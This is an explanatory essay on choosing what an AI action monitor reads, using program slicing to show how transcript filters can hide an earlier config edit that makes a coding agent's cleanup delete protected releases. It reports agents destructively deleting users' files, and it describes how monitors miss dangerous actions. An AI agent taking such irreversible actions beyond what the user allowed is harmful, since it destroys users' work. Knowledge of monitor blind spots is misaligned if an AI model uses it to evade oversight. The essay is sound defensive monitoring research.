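# Choosing What an AI Action Monitor Sees: Relevance Filtering and Program Slicing

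## What an action monitor reads and what a filter removes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web browser. The model only produces text. To read a file or start a program, it writes a tool call. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the resulting text, called the tool result. The model reads the result and issues its next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session with a coding agent may involve hundreds of these rounds, on the user's own machine and with the user's privileges.

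The transcript is the ordered record of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results. An action monitor is a separate model that reads some or all of the transcript and judges the action the agent has just proposed. It can let the action run, block it, or pass it to a person. The monitor's view is the text it receives for one decision. The filter is the procedure that produces this view from the transcript and any other state the designer can access. A procedure that passes on the entire transcript also counts as a filter. Designers remove text because shorter views take less compute to process and because monitors sometimes judge better with less to read. But a filter may remove the one earlier step that makes the action dangerous.

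A monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through (the false-negative rate), and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks (the false-positive rate). Judging a monitor requires both. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents security-testing tasks that tempted them to go beyond the permitted targets, yet only 7.7% of the 4,897 tool calls collected were violations. A monitor that approved every call would be right about 92.3% of them and have a false alarm rate of zero, but its miss rate would be 100%.

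Lowering a monitor's false alarm rate usually raises its miss rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for the monitor on the company's coding agent. A quick first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the calls it flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is based on 52 real cases, so one case changes it by about two points.

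### Before the action or after it

The harness holds a proposed tool call until a before-action monitor returns its verdict. An after-action monitor reads the record once the action, or the whole run, is over. Caldwell and colleagues write a run as a user message $u$ followed by pairs $(a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_N, o_N)$ of tool calls and their outputs. An after-action monitor can receive the whole sequence. At step $k$, a before-action monitor can receive the proposed call $a_k$ and the part of the run that precedes it, which they write $\tau_{<k}$, but not the output $o_k$, because the call hasn't run yet.

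Engineers who check running systems against formal rules know that judging events as they happen is a handicap. According to *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026), a monitor working in real time must give immediate verdicts on local information, while one working afterwards can reason over the entire execution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) roughly measures the difference for language models that look for faults in written reasoning. Their miss rate was 42.2% when judging step by step and 38.3% with the completed text. The paper warns against reading the gap as a calibrated penalty for deciding early, and checking an argument is quite different from approving a shell command, but it seems plausible that judging early increases misses in both.

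The reason to decide early anyway is that some actions can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the 207 with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion, and where the reports made the outcome clear, 40% of the harm was partly or wholly unrecoverable. People post about disasters more readily than about near misses, so these shares describe the reports and not agent use in general. Reviewing actions afterward can't prevent a deletion, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers trace what agents do, lists debugging, audit and recovery as uses for it.

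An agent can also do damage quickly. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or more than 400 files a second. One compromise is to run the monitor alongside the agent without pausing the agent. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, points out that a severe error can then become unrecoverable before the inspection finishes. At 400 files a second, an agent would delete about 600 files during an inspection of a second and a half.

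A before-action monitor has little time per decision because the agent has to wait for it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) reports timings for 277 tool-use steps. The agent alone took 3.75 seconds per step. The paper's monitor, which writes out a reason along with its verdict, added 1.57 seconds, and a small classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" added 0.15. Over forty calls, the monitor would add about a minute to the agent's own two and a half. An after-action reviewer could spend ten minutes on the same run without keeping anyone waiting.

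Some designers save time by checking less often. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the run once, just before the agent's final reply, because the delay from checking each call would add up. A harmful reply can still be blocked at that point, but a harmful deletion will already have happened. Other designers exempt the actions that look least risky. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal deployment with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran unreviewed inside a sandbox with restricted access to the rest of the machine. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied 7.

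### A cleanup that goes wrong

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a coding agent is working on a server that keeps build output (the files produced when a project compiles) in one directory and finished releases in another. The transcript is 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

| Step | What happens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to delete old build output and says not to touch releases | 50 |
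| 2 | The agent reads `build.env`, a settings file, which gives `BUILD_DIR=/srv/build` | 150 |
| 3 | To make a packaging test pass, the agent edits the file to `BUILD_DIR=/srv/releases` | 200 |
| 4–39 | Test runs and their logs | 59,480 |
| 40 | The agent checks for a lock file, the usual sign that another program is busy there, and finds none | 100 |
| 41 | The agent proposes to run `./clean.sh` | 20 |

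The script `clean.sh` deletes whatever directory `BUILD_DIR` names. It was on the disk before the session began, and the agent never displayed it, so its text isn't in the transcript. Including it would add 300 tokens.

Step 41 looks fine on its own. The user asked for a cleanup, and the script's name suggests one. The lock-file check just before it even makes the agent look careful. Zhong and colleagues found that people face the same problem when coding agents ask them for approval. `python3 setup.py` appears routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code the script contains. They also point out that a program's effects can depend on its arguments and environment. Here the relevant part of the environment is a single line in `build.env`, which the agent changed 38 steps earlier.

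Step 3 also looked fine at the time. Pointing `BUILD_DIR` at the releases directory to get a test to pass is a bit sloppy, but the edit deletes nothing and anyone can reverse it. If the file were inside the project directory, Anthropic's monitor would not check the edit, because users can review such changes later through version control. Skipping these edits is a sensible way to reduce the monitor's work, but it means the monitor can prevent the loss only at step 41, when the script runs with the edited path.

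*DreamGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks risk as it builds up over a run. The paper distinguishes actions that are hazardous at the current step from actions that look benign on their own but contribute to a hazardous outcome when combined with earlier steps. Running `clean.sh` has features of both, because the harm would be immediate but a monitor could recognize it only from the earlier steps and the script.

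The agent changed a setting to fix a test, worked through a long stretch of logs, and returned to the cleanup without connecting it to the earlier change. No one intended harm. Anthropic lists honest mistakes as one of four reasons an agent might do something dangerous, along with excessive initiative, instructions planted by an attacker, and goals of the agent's own. Its example of an honest mistake is an agent that assumes a shared resource is a test resource.

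Real accidents have also happened because a name led somewhere other than where the agent supposed, as with `BUILD_DIR`. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that names the user's home directory, to set up a temporary directory, and had then deleted the home directory by mistake. This mostly happened with full access switched on and no sandbox or action monitor. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) traces the loss of the 48,000 files to 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to other places on the disk. The agent was clearing out a test copy, followed the pointers, and reached the user's working files, which the user had told it to leave alone.

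An agent that makes an honest mistake doesn't write anything incriminating, so a filter that searched the 60,000 tokens for signs of bad intent would find nothing.

### What the monitor could conclude from each view

Suppose the monitor sees only step 41, which is 20 tokens long. It can either approve a script it has no information about or block every such script and raise many false alarms. Adding the user's message brings the total to 70 tokens. If anything, this makes the monitor more likely to approve, because the command now appears to carry out the user's request for deletion.

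Adding the script as well (370 tokens) clearly helps, because the monitor can now tell that the command deletes whatever `BUILD_DIR` names and that it should check the value. If the filter then includes step 2 but omits step 3 (520 tokens), the monitor reads that `BUILD_DIR` is `/srv/build`, that the script deletes `BUILD_DIR`, and that the user wants old build output gone. It approves the command, which is reasonable given that evidence, and the command deletes the releases. The outdated value does more damage than no value would have, because without it the monitor might have treated the target of the deletion as unknown.

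The full transcript is not enough either. A careful monitor that read all 60,000 tokens could notice that `build.env` now points at the releases, but it would have to guess that `clean.sh` uses the variable. Steps 1, 3 and 41 and the script total 570 tokens, less than 1% of the transcript's length, and together they show that the command would delete `/srv/releases`, which the user had put off limits.

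Those 570 tokens are easy to pick out with hindsight, but a filter has to pick them out at step 41, after 36 intervening steps of test runs and logs. Any of those test runs might have rewritten `build.env` and set `BUILD_DIR` back. To drop the logs safely, the filter needs a reason to believe that no test run did this, and the logs being long and boring isn't one.

Caldwell and colleagues treat the filter as a function, $\varphi(\tau_{<k}, a_k)$, which they call a transcript strategy. It takes the earlier transcript and the proposed call and returns what the judge will read. The `clean.sh` case needs a third input, say $s_k$, for the files and settings outside the transcript at that moment, because the script was never in the transcript for a filter to select. Some deployed monitors already use such state. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes showing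 the monitor a repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does.

How much can be removed from a monitor's view is partly an empirical question. In the study by Caldwell and colleagues, five professional penetration testers (people who attack systems with the owner's permission) labelled every call after reading the user's request and the whole transcript up to that point. Language models were then asked to reproduce the majority label from views of different sizes. The design is good but has two limits. The testers disagreed on 11.9% of the calls, and for those calls the "correct" label is only the majority opinion. They also saw only what the transcript contained, so at step 41 they would have lacked the script, as the monitor did.

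A stricter standard would be based on everything that bears on the action, including files, and on what follows from it. Program slicing, the theory of which parts of a program can affect a chosen result, supplies such a standard. No filter can prevent a monitor from reasoning badly, even if the monitor has a perfect view. The filter's designer has to decide which text the filter can remove without changing what the monitor could correctly conclude.

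## What program slicing guarantees

Program slicing reduces a program to the statements that can affect one chosen result. It comes from debugging, where a programmer who finds a wrong value on line 400 wants to see only the lines that could have produced it. Mark Weiser found in an early study that experienced programmers pick out these lines in their heads. Tip (1994), in *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques*, dates Weiser's original definition to 1979. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, gives the full definition, an algorithm and some measurements.

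The designer of a monitor's filter also wants to delete most of a record without losing anything that matters. Weiser's definition makes this goal exact, but it comes with conditions that are easy to overlook.

### A criterion and a smaller program

A slicing criterion is a pair $(i, V)$, where $i$ is a statement in the program and $V$ is a set of variables. Choosing a criterion means choosing to preserve the values of the variables in $V$ each time the program reaches $i$.

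Weiser makes this exact with a trace. A run of a program $P$ gives a list

$$T = (n_1, s_1)(n_2, s_2)\dots(n_k, s_k)$$

where $n_j$ is the $j$-th statement to run and $s_j$ holds the value of every variable just before it runs. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_{(i,V)}(T)$ discards every pair except those for statement $i$, and within those pairs it discards every value except those of the variables in $V$. A slice of $P$ on $(i, V)$ is any runnable program $S$ that meets two conditions:

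1. Deleting zero or more statements from $P$ produces $S$.
2. Whenever $P$ halts on an input with trace $T$, $S$ also halts on that input, with a trace $T'$ such that $\mathrm{Proj}_{(i,V)}(T') = \mathrm{Proj}_{(i,V)}(T)$.

If $S$ no longer contains statement $i$, the comparison uses the nearest later statement that $S$ does contain.

This definition prevents a slice from omitting too much but doesn't limit how much it keeps, so every program is a slice of itself. The definition also doesn't allow rewording, so even an accurate summary of a program isn't a slice of it.

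A monitor reads its view and never runs it, so the slice it sees does not have to be an executable program. Horwitz and colleagues (1990) distinguish two slicing problems, and one of them requires only the set of all statements and conditions that might affect the value of a variable $x$ at a point $p$.

### Data dependence

To find a slice, Weiser first lists two sets for each statement $n$. $\mathrm{REF}(n)$ contains the variables whose values $n$ uses, and $\mathrm{DEF}(n)$ contains the variables whose values it changes. A later statement $b$ is data dependent on an earlier statement $a$ if $a$ sets a variable that $b$ uses and the program can get from $a$ to $b$ without setting that variable again.

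```
1  dir = "/srv/build"
2  log = "cleanup.log"
3  old = dir
4  dir = "/srv/releases"
5  n = length(log)
6  target = dir + "/tmp"
7  print(n)
8  delete(target)
```

Line 8 uses `target`, which line 6 sets using `dir`. Lines 1 and 4 both set `dir`, but line 4 overwrites the value from line 1 before line 6 reads it, so line 6 depends only on line 4. Line 3 uses the value from line 1, but no later line uses `old`. The slice on `target` at line 8 therefore contains lines 4 and 6, and anyone who also wants to see the deletion can add line 8.

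In the `clean.sh` case, step 3 overwrote the value from step 2 in the same way, so a filter that followed data dependences would have kept step 3 and dropped step 2.

### Control dependence

Values are only half of the matter, because a program also decides which statements to run.

```
1  mode = read_setting("MODE")
2  dir = "/srv/build"
3  n = count_files(dir)
4  if mode == "test":
5      dir = "/srv/releases"
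6  print(n)
7  if lock_exists(): stop
8  delete(dir)
```

Line 5 doesn't always run, so the value of `dir` that line 8 uses may come from line 2 or line 5, and line 8 is data dependent on both. The value of `mode` also affects what line 8 deletes, through the test on line 4, even though neither line 8 nor any line that sets `dir` uses `mode`.

Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (1987), define this kind of influence with a notion called post-dominance. They draw the program as a control flow graph, with an arrow from each statement to every statement that can run directly after it and a single STOP node at the end. A node $W$ post-dominates another node $V$ if every path from $V$ to STOP passes through $W$. In other words, once the program has reached $V$, it can't finish without running $W$. A node $Y$ is then control dependent on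 a node $X$ when two things hold:

1. Some path leads from $X$ to $Y$ on which $Y$ post-dominates every node in between.
2. $Y$ does not post-dominate $X$.

So one way out of $X$ makes $Y$ certain to run, and the other leaves open that it won't.

Line 5 is control dependent on line 4, as the indentation suggests. Line 6 isn't, because the program reaches it whichever way the test on line 4 comes out. Line 8 is control dependent on line 7 even though it isn't indented, because `stop` ends the program and skips the deletion.

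The agent in the `clean.sh` case also checked for a lock file at step 40, before proposing the deletion. If it would have waited after finding one, its proposal was control dependent on that check. But the decision happened inside a language model, so there is no control flow graph that would show the dependence.

### Walking the graph backwards

Ferrante and colleagues put both kinds of dependence into one graph, the program dependence graph. Its nodes are the statements and conditions of the program, and its edges are the data and control dependences between them. They designed it for compilers that rearrange code to run faster, and slicing is a side use to which they give a single page. For the second program above, assuming that `count_files` and `lock_exists` change nothing, the graph has these edges:

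| Line | Uses a value set on | Runs or not because of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | program start |
| 2 | – | program start |
| 3 | line 2 | program start |
| 4 | line 1 | program start |
| 5 | – | line 4 |
| 6 | line 3 | program start |
| 7 | – | program start |
| 8 | lines 2 and 5 | line 7 |

A backward slice contains every line that can reach the criterion along a chain of edges. The slice for the deletion on line 8 starts with line 8 and the lines it depends on, which are 2, 5 and 7. Lines 2 and 7 depend only on the start of the program. Line 5 depends on line 4, which uses the value from line 1, so the slice also includes lines 4 and 1. Line 1 adds nothing new, so the full slice is lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. It leaves out lines 3 and 6, which count the files and print the count.

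The walk takes time proportional to the size of the graph, because it follows each edge at most once. Building the graph takes more work, and any error in the slice will come from that step.

### When the guarantee holds

A slice computed this way is sound, meaning that it contains everything that can affect the criterion, if the graph contains every dependence. Weiser calls such slices conservative. They may include statements that make no difference, but deleting everything outside the slice is safe. Three things can undermine this guarantee.

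One is termination, since condition 2 of the definition applies only to inputs on which the original program halts. Suppose `count_files` on line 3 hangs because of a faulty disk. The original program never reaches line 8, but the slice omits line 3, so it continues and deletes the directory. Weiser notes that no method can guarantee that a slice will hang whenever the original does. This matters little for past steps in a transcript, because a step that has returned a result has evidently finished. A command that the agent left running in the background is an exception.

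Aliasing is a more serious problem. Two names are aliases if they refer to the same storage, so a change made through one also changes what the other refers to. An analysis that compares only names will miss the dependence. Ferrante and colleagues describe three cases, in order of increasing difficulty. If the programmer has declared two names equivalent, the analysis can treat them as synonyms. If aliases arise because one procedure passes variables to another, the analysis has to examine the procedures together. Pointers in a language such as C can point to anything, which can prevent the analysis from building the graph at all. In the worst case, it has to assume that every object is an alias of every other. File systems have aliases too, such as the folder pointers in the 48,000-file accident. A graph built from folder names alone would have had no edge between the cleanup and the user's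 working files.

If a program calls an external routine whose source code is unavailable, Weiser requires the analysis to assume the worst case, that the routine uses and changes every variable it could reach. Any slice that depends on one of those variables must then include the call.

This rule limits how much the filter can drop from the `clean.sh` transcript. Without a record of which files the test runs wrote, a sound slice at step 41 has to contain all of those commands. If the filter had a list of the files each command changed, and `build.env` wasn't on any of the lists, it could drop the test runs as far as the value of `BUILD_DIR` is concerned. The rule also applies to `clean.sh` itself. Without the script's text, the filter has to treat the script as able to use anything on the disk, so no earlier change to a file is safe to leave out.

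Without information about side effects, a sound filter has to keep nearly everything. Knowing what a step could have changed makes it possible to remove its text safely.

### Why nobody can compute the smallest slice

It would be convenient to require the smallest slice that still meets Weiser's conditions. Weiser proved that no algorithm can find it for every program, using a fragment like this one:

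```
1  read(x)
2  if x > 0:
       f()          # any computation that doesn't involve x
3      x = 1
4  else: x = 2
5  write(x)
```

No algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because such an algorithm could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If `f()` finishes, line 3 sets `x` to 1 for every positive input, so a slice on the value of `x` at line 5 would give wrong values without line 3. If `f()` never finishes, the original program doesn't halt on positive inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover them and the smallest slice omits line 3. Checking whether the smallest slice contains line 3 would therefore reveal whether `f()` finishes, and `f()` can be any computation.

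The proof doesn't rule out algorithms whose slices are usually close to the smallest. But even for ordinary code, a dependence graph includes too much. The statement `size = n * 0` uses `n`, so the graph has an edge from whatever set `n`, although `n` can't change the result. A chain of genuine dependences can also have no effect on the output. In Weiser's example, a loop passes a constant from one variable to the next until the constant reaches a test that chooses between two assignments. The constant can't affect the output, because by the time it reaches the test, both assignments have already run, and they set the output to the same value every time.

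A sound view will therefore always contain some harmless text. A filter's designer can try to reduce it case by case, but no filter can keep exactly the relevant steps for every program an agent might run.

### How large slices are in practice

*An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) computed every slice of 43 programs, the largest of them 136,000 lines long. With its most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under one third of the program.

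Two of its other results matter for the design of a filter, and the first concerns calling context. Suppose a program uses the same helper procedure to tidy up the name of a log file and the name of a directory it will delete. A slice on the directory name has to enter the helper. If the slicer doesn't track which call it entered through, it will exit through both, and the slice will also include everything that affects the log file's name. Ignoring calling context made slices 50% larger, which brings the average to nearly half the program. Weiser's method can have this problem because, once it enters a procedure, it continues to every place that calls the procedure. Horwitz and colleagues introduced a graph for programs with many procedures that they intended to support slicing across calls.

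The second concerns the unit of selection. Slices made of whole functions were 33% larger than slices made of single statements, which seems a modest increase for keeping text in pieces that a reader can follow. A filter must similarly choose between keeping whole tool results and keeping single lines from them. Even statement-level slices can keep neighboring statements together. When Weiser sliced 19 student-written compilers, each between 500 and 900 statements long, the surviving statements came in unbroken runs of nearly 12 on average.

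A third of the `clean.sh` transcript would be 20,000 tokens, about 35 times the 570 that were enough to recognize the danger. The one-third figure isn't a reliable forecast for transcripts, because the parts of a compiler or an editor are probably more tightly connected than forty steps of an agent's work. But it does suggest that a slice that is sound for all possible inputs is rarely small. A monitor only has to account for the one series of steps the agent has taken by step 41.

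### Slices of a single run

A static slice covers every input the program could receive, while a dynamic slice covers only one run. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, add the input to the criterion, which becomes a triple $(x, I^q, V)$, where $x$ is the input, $I^q$ is the instruction $I$ at position $q$ in the run, and $V$ is again a set of variables. When run on $x$, the slice must reach a corresponding point with the same values for the variables in $V$, but on any other input it may behave differently from the original program.

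A dynamic slice can be much smaller than a static one. Agrawal and Horgan (1990), in a paper also called *Dynamic Program Slicing*, use a program that reads a number `X` and sets `Y` in one of three ways, depending on whether `X` is negative, zero or positive. The static slice on the final value of `Y` contains six statements, including all three assignments. For a run in which `X` is −1, the dynamic slice contains three: the one that reads `X`, the test for a negative number and the assignment that ran.

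Information from a particular run also reduces the aliasing problem. Korel and Laski point out that a static analysis usually treats an array as one variable because it can't tell which element `a[i]` will refer to. During a run the value of `i` is known, so a dynamic analysis can treat each element as a separate variable. Similarly, a script that deletes `$BUILD_DIR` could delete any directory, but a record of the run can show which one it deleted.

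Agrawal and Horgan tried several ways of computing such slices. Their first method took the ordinary dependence graph and ignored every statement that hadn't run. This kept too much, because a statement can run and set a value that nothing later uses. Their second method ignored every dependence that hadn't occurred during the run. That was accurate for programs without loops. In a loop, though, a statement may get its input from one place on the first pass and from another on the second, and the graph had only one node for both passes. They solved this by giving each execution of a statement its own node. The resulting dynamic dependence graph yields accurate slices but grows with the length of the run, so they also devised a reduced form that adds nodes only when a new slice arises.

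Before settling on separate nodes, they considered erasing a statement's old dependences each time it ran again, but this produces wrong slices. Suppose the first pass of a loop computes `y`, derives `z` from it and saves `z` in `a`. The second pass computes `y` with a different statement and derives `z` again without saving it. The final value of `a` came from the first `y`, but because the old dependences were erased, the slice includes the statement that computed the second `y` and omits the one that computed the first. A filter that kept only the latest reading of each file would make the same mistake whenever an agent copied a value out of a file that later changed.

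Korel and Laski note that finding the smallest dynamic slice is undecidable too, so practical methods again produce slices that may be larger than necessary. Wang and Roychoudhury (2007), in *Dynamic Slicing on Java Bytecode Traces*, prove that their algorithm returns exactly the steps that the dynamic dependence graph connects to the criterion. The proof assumes the graph is correct. Their slicer can rely on the graph because they modified the Java virtual machine to record which objects and array elements each instruction accessed.

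The forty steps before the proposed deletion have already happened in one particular way, so a before-action monitor's filter can use single-run dependences for them if it has a good enough record. But the script, `clean.sh`, hasn't run yet. Suppose it first looks for a file called `override` and, if the file exists, takes the directory from there. The filter can't tell from the script's text which branch will run, so it has to treat the script as a static slicer would and keep any earlier step that could matter to either branch.

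Researchers have recently used slices to choose what a language model reads. *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to fix bugs in Java programs, giving it a static slice of the failing test and a dynamic slice of the program under test. In one example, a search function returns a position in text that the program has already deleted. A model given only the failing check patches the wrong thing because the check doesn't show the deletion. A large amount of source code includes the line that shortens the text, but that line is hard to find among the rest. The sliced version shows the deletion and the line that records the new length together, and the model finds the fault.

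This closely resembles `clean.sh`, because in both cases an earlier change of state explains a later action that looks fine. CausalRepair fixed 313 bugs in a standard collection, and the next best system fixed 236 with the same underlying model. Slicing can't explain the whole difference, because CausalRepair also lets the model retry after failed attempts and then generates variations on patches that pass. Retrying also makes omissions less harmful. If the slice lacks a necessary line, the test fails and the model tries again, whereas a monitor that lacks a necessary line may approve a deletion.

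### When something matters because it didn't happen

A dynamic slice can omit a check that had no effect on the given input but would matter on another, whereas a static slice keeps it. Korel and Laski's paper contains an example, though they use it to show how small a slice can be. Their fifteen-line program sorts an array. For the array (2, 4), which is already in order, the dynamic slice on the second element of the output has two lines, one that reads the array and one that prints it. The slice omits the comparison because it led to no swap and so didn't change the second element. The slice is correct for (2, 4), but on (4, 2) it prints 2 as the second element, while the full program prints 4.

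The deletion program from earlier shows the same thing. Suppose `MODE` is `prod` and no lock file exists. Lines 1 to 8 all run except line 5. The value of `dir` at line 8 came from line 2, and line 8 ran because of the condition on line 7, so the dynamic slice is lines 2, 7 and 8. It leaves out lines 1 and 4, yet if the setting had been `test`, the program would have deleted the releases. The setting mattered because it prevented an assignment, and a dynamic slice contains only dependences that occurred.

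Relevant slicing is the repair. Wang and Roychoudhury trace the idea to Agrawal, Horgan and colleagues (1993), in *Incremental Regression Testing*, and to Gyimóthy, Beszédes and Forgács, in *An Efficient Relevant Slicing Method for Debugging* (1999). It adds statements that didn't affect the criterion but could have if they had come out differently. The additional edges are called potential dependences. In Wang and Roychoudhury's definition, a step $\beta$ is potentially dependent on an earlier branch $\beta'$ if:

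1. $\beta$ doesn't already depend on $\beta'$ through the dynamic data and control dependences of the run.
2. $\beta$ uses a variable that nothing set between $\beta'$ and $\beta$, but that some statement might have set if $\beta'$ had gone another way.
3. $\beta'$ did not go that way in this run.

Line 8 meets all three conditions with respect to line 4. It doesn't depend on line 4 in this run, it uses `dir`, and line 5 would have set `dir` on the branch that the program didn't take. The relevant slice therefore includes line 4, and it also includes line 1 because line 4 uses `mode`.

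| Slice on `dir` at line 8, with `MODE` set to `prod` | Lines |
|---|---|
| Static | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| Dynamic | 2, 7, 8 |
| Relevant | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 |

Wang and Roychoudhury give the general rule that the dynamic slice is part of the relevant slice, which is part of the static slice. They report that relevant slices of their Java programs were close in size to dynamic ones, so the repair seems to add little text. But Condition 2 concerns code that never ran, so the slicer needs the program's text as well as the record of the run, and it needs an estimate of which variables the unused branch might have set. With pointers or arrays, that estimate will again be too broad.

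The relevant slice also omits line 5, because the slice contains only statements that ran. A programmer can look up the skipped branch in the source code, but a monitor that received only the slice would see a test for `mode == "test"` with nothing after it, and could not tell that the result of the test affected the releases. A filter built on relevant slicing should probably show the skipped assignment too.

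How much the blind spot matters depends on what the monitor has to judge. Lines 2, 7 and 8 are enough if it only has to work out which directory this run will delete, but not if approval lets the agent run the same program again under other settings. The blind spot also matters when the danger is that the program skipped a precaution. Suppose a user wants a backup before any deletion, but a script makes one only if the disk has room, and the disk is full. A dynamic slice on whether a backup exists goes back to the start of the run, when there was none, and leaves out the test for disk space. Adding potential dependences brings that test back. But no version of a slice on the name of the deleted directory would include the backup code, because the backup has no effect on the name.

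### Thin slices leave things out on purpose

The methods so far all try to include every influence of a given kind. In *Thin Slicing*, Sridharan, Fink and Bodík (2007) argue that this makes slices too large for people to use. They mainly blame an overly broad definition of relevance, which more precise analysis wouldn't fix. A thin slice contains only producers, the statements that compute the value in question or pass it along.

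The statements left out are what they call explainers, which come in two sorts. Some show why a producer could run at all, and these correspond to control dependences. The others show why two different names refer to the same object. A set of slides on *Thin Slicing* has an example of seven short statements, here with line numbers added:

```
1  x = new A()
2  z = x
3  y = new B()
4  w = x
5  w.f = y
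6  if (w == z)
7      v = z.f
```

Line 7 reads the field `f` of the object `z` and stores it in `v`. The thin slice on `v` contains lines 3, 5 and 7, which create the value, store it in the field and read it back. But line 5 writes to `w.f` and line 7 reads from `z.f`. Lines 1, 2 and 4 show that these are the same field, because they make `w` and `z` refer to the same object. Those lines are explainers, and so is the test on line 6. Producers and explainers, followed all the way back, make up the whole traditional slice, so anyone who can ask for the explainers can recover everything the thin slice omits.

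According to the slides, the thin slice alone was enough for about half of the debugging and comprehension tasks the researchers tried, and the other tasks often needed only a couple more statements. The slides give the number of tasks as "several", so the share is rough. A programmer was also in charge of the tasks and could notice when something was unexplained and expand the slice there.

The statements that a thin slice omits are often the ones that would show an action monitor the danger. The thin slice of the deletion program on `dir` at line 8 contains lines 2, 5 and 8. Unlike the dynamic slice, it shows both directories that the program might delete, but it omits the check for a lock file and the setting that determines which directory is deleted.

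Leaving out aliasing is worse. Suppose an agent replaces `/srv/build` with a link to `/srv/releases` early in a session to save disk space, and much later proposes to delete every file inside `/srv/build`. The steps that produced the path are all harmless. The step that created the link only explains why two paths lead to the same files, so a thin slice would omit it. The monitor would see what looks like a routine cleanup of build output and have no reason to ask for more. A designer who wants views as short as thin slices could make an exception for steps that change what a name refers to, such as creating a link, mounting a disk or redefining a variable like `$HOME`. A session usually has few such steps, and they take up little text.

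## Stating what the monitor has to judge

A slicer can't drop any lines until someone tells it which values to preserve, and a filter for an action monitor needs the same kind of criterion. The designer has to state that criterion as questions about things that steps in the transcript set. "Is this action safe?" doesn't work because no step sets a value called safety. Three questions cover most of what action monitors judge: what the action will do, whether the user authorised it, and where its arguments came from.

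Deployed monitors already judge an action's effects separately from whether the user authorised it. Anthropic gives its monitor one set of rules for working out an action's real-world impact and another for reading what the user has agreed to. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a reviewer that can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. The separation matters because a monitor can get one of these judgements right and the other wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to, so more text about the command's effects wouldn't have helped. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the monitor would treat this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history.

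### What will the action do?

In the `clean.sh` case, the criterion could be two values just after step 41: which files are gone, and whether another program was using them. *Success Leaves Detours* (2026), which turns an agent's roundabout run into a short walkthrough, has a simple rule for finding the steps that bear on such values. The rule starts with a list $R$ of facts to explain and goes backwards through the run. It keeps step $t$ if that step produced any fact on the list, and then updates the list:

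$$R \leftarrow (R \setminus \mathrm{Eff}_t) \cup \mathrm{Pre}_t$$

Here $\mathrm{Eff}_t$ is the set of facts the step made true, and $\mathrm{Pre}_t$ is the set of facts it needed. In the paper's example, the run ends with an open gate. The rule keeps the steps in which the agent asks a technician, searches a desk, takes the code and unlocks the gate, and it drops the detours.

Since `clean.sh` deletes whatever `BUILD_DIR` names, the list at step 41 contains the value of `BUILD_DIR` and the presence or absence of a lock file. Going backwards:

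- Step 40 supplies the fact about the lock file, so the filter keeps the step and strikes the fact off the list.
- Steps 39 to 4 supply nothing on the list, provided the harness has recorded which files the test runs wrote.
- Step 3 sets `BUILD_DIR`, so the filter keeps it and strikes off the value.
- Step 2 reports a value for `BUILD_DIR`, but the list no longer contains `BUILD_DIR`, so the filter drops it.

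The effect slice is therefore steps 3, 40 and 41 and the script, which total 620 tokens. Step 2 would go back into the slice if step 3 had built the new path from the old one, for example by adding a subfolder to the path already in the file, because step 3 would then need the old value.

To use the rule in its filter, a monitor should also list absences, such as "no backup" and "no lock file", as facts. *Success Leaves Detours* counts only the facts that a step adds, so it would miss a step that deletes the only backup, even though the missing backup makes a later deletion permanent. Step 40 raises the same problem, because the agent looked for a lock file and found none.

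The filter could also reread `build.env` at step 41. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) ranks evidence similarly for a model that reviews finished runs for overstepping, placing snapshots of the final files above the edits that produced them, and recorded state above the agent's closing message. Rereading `build.env` would give the monitor the right directory even if a test run had rewritten the file and the change wasn't recorded. But it wouldn't show that the agent had changed the setting, which matters for the origin question.

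### Did the user authorise it?

The monitor must determine what an action does before it can compare the action with the user's wishes, so the authorisation slice contains the effect slice. It also contains the user's message from step 1, which brings the total to 670 tokens, about 1% of the transcript.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) bases a user's intent on the content of the request, since software cannot observe a mental state. It separates the user's stated request from the system's interpretation, which may narrow the agent's permissions but never widen them. In the `clean.sh` case, "free up disk space" would be a reasonable guess at the user's purpose, but treating it as the request would widen the agent's permissions and lose the exception for releases.

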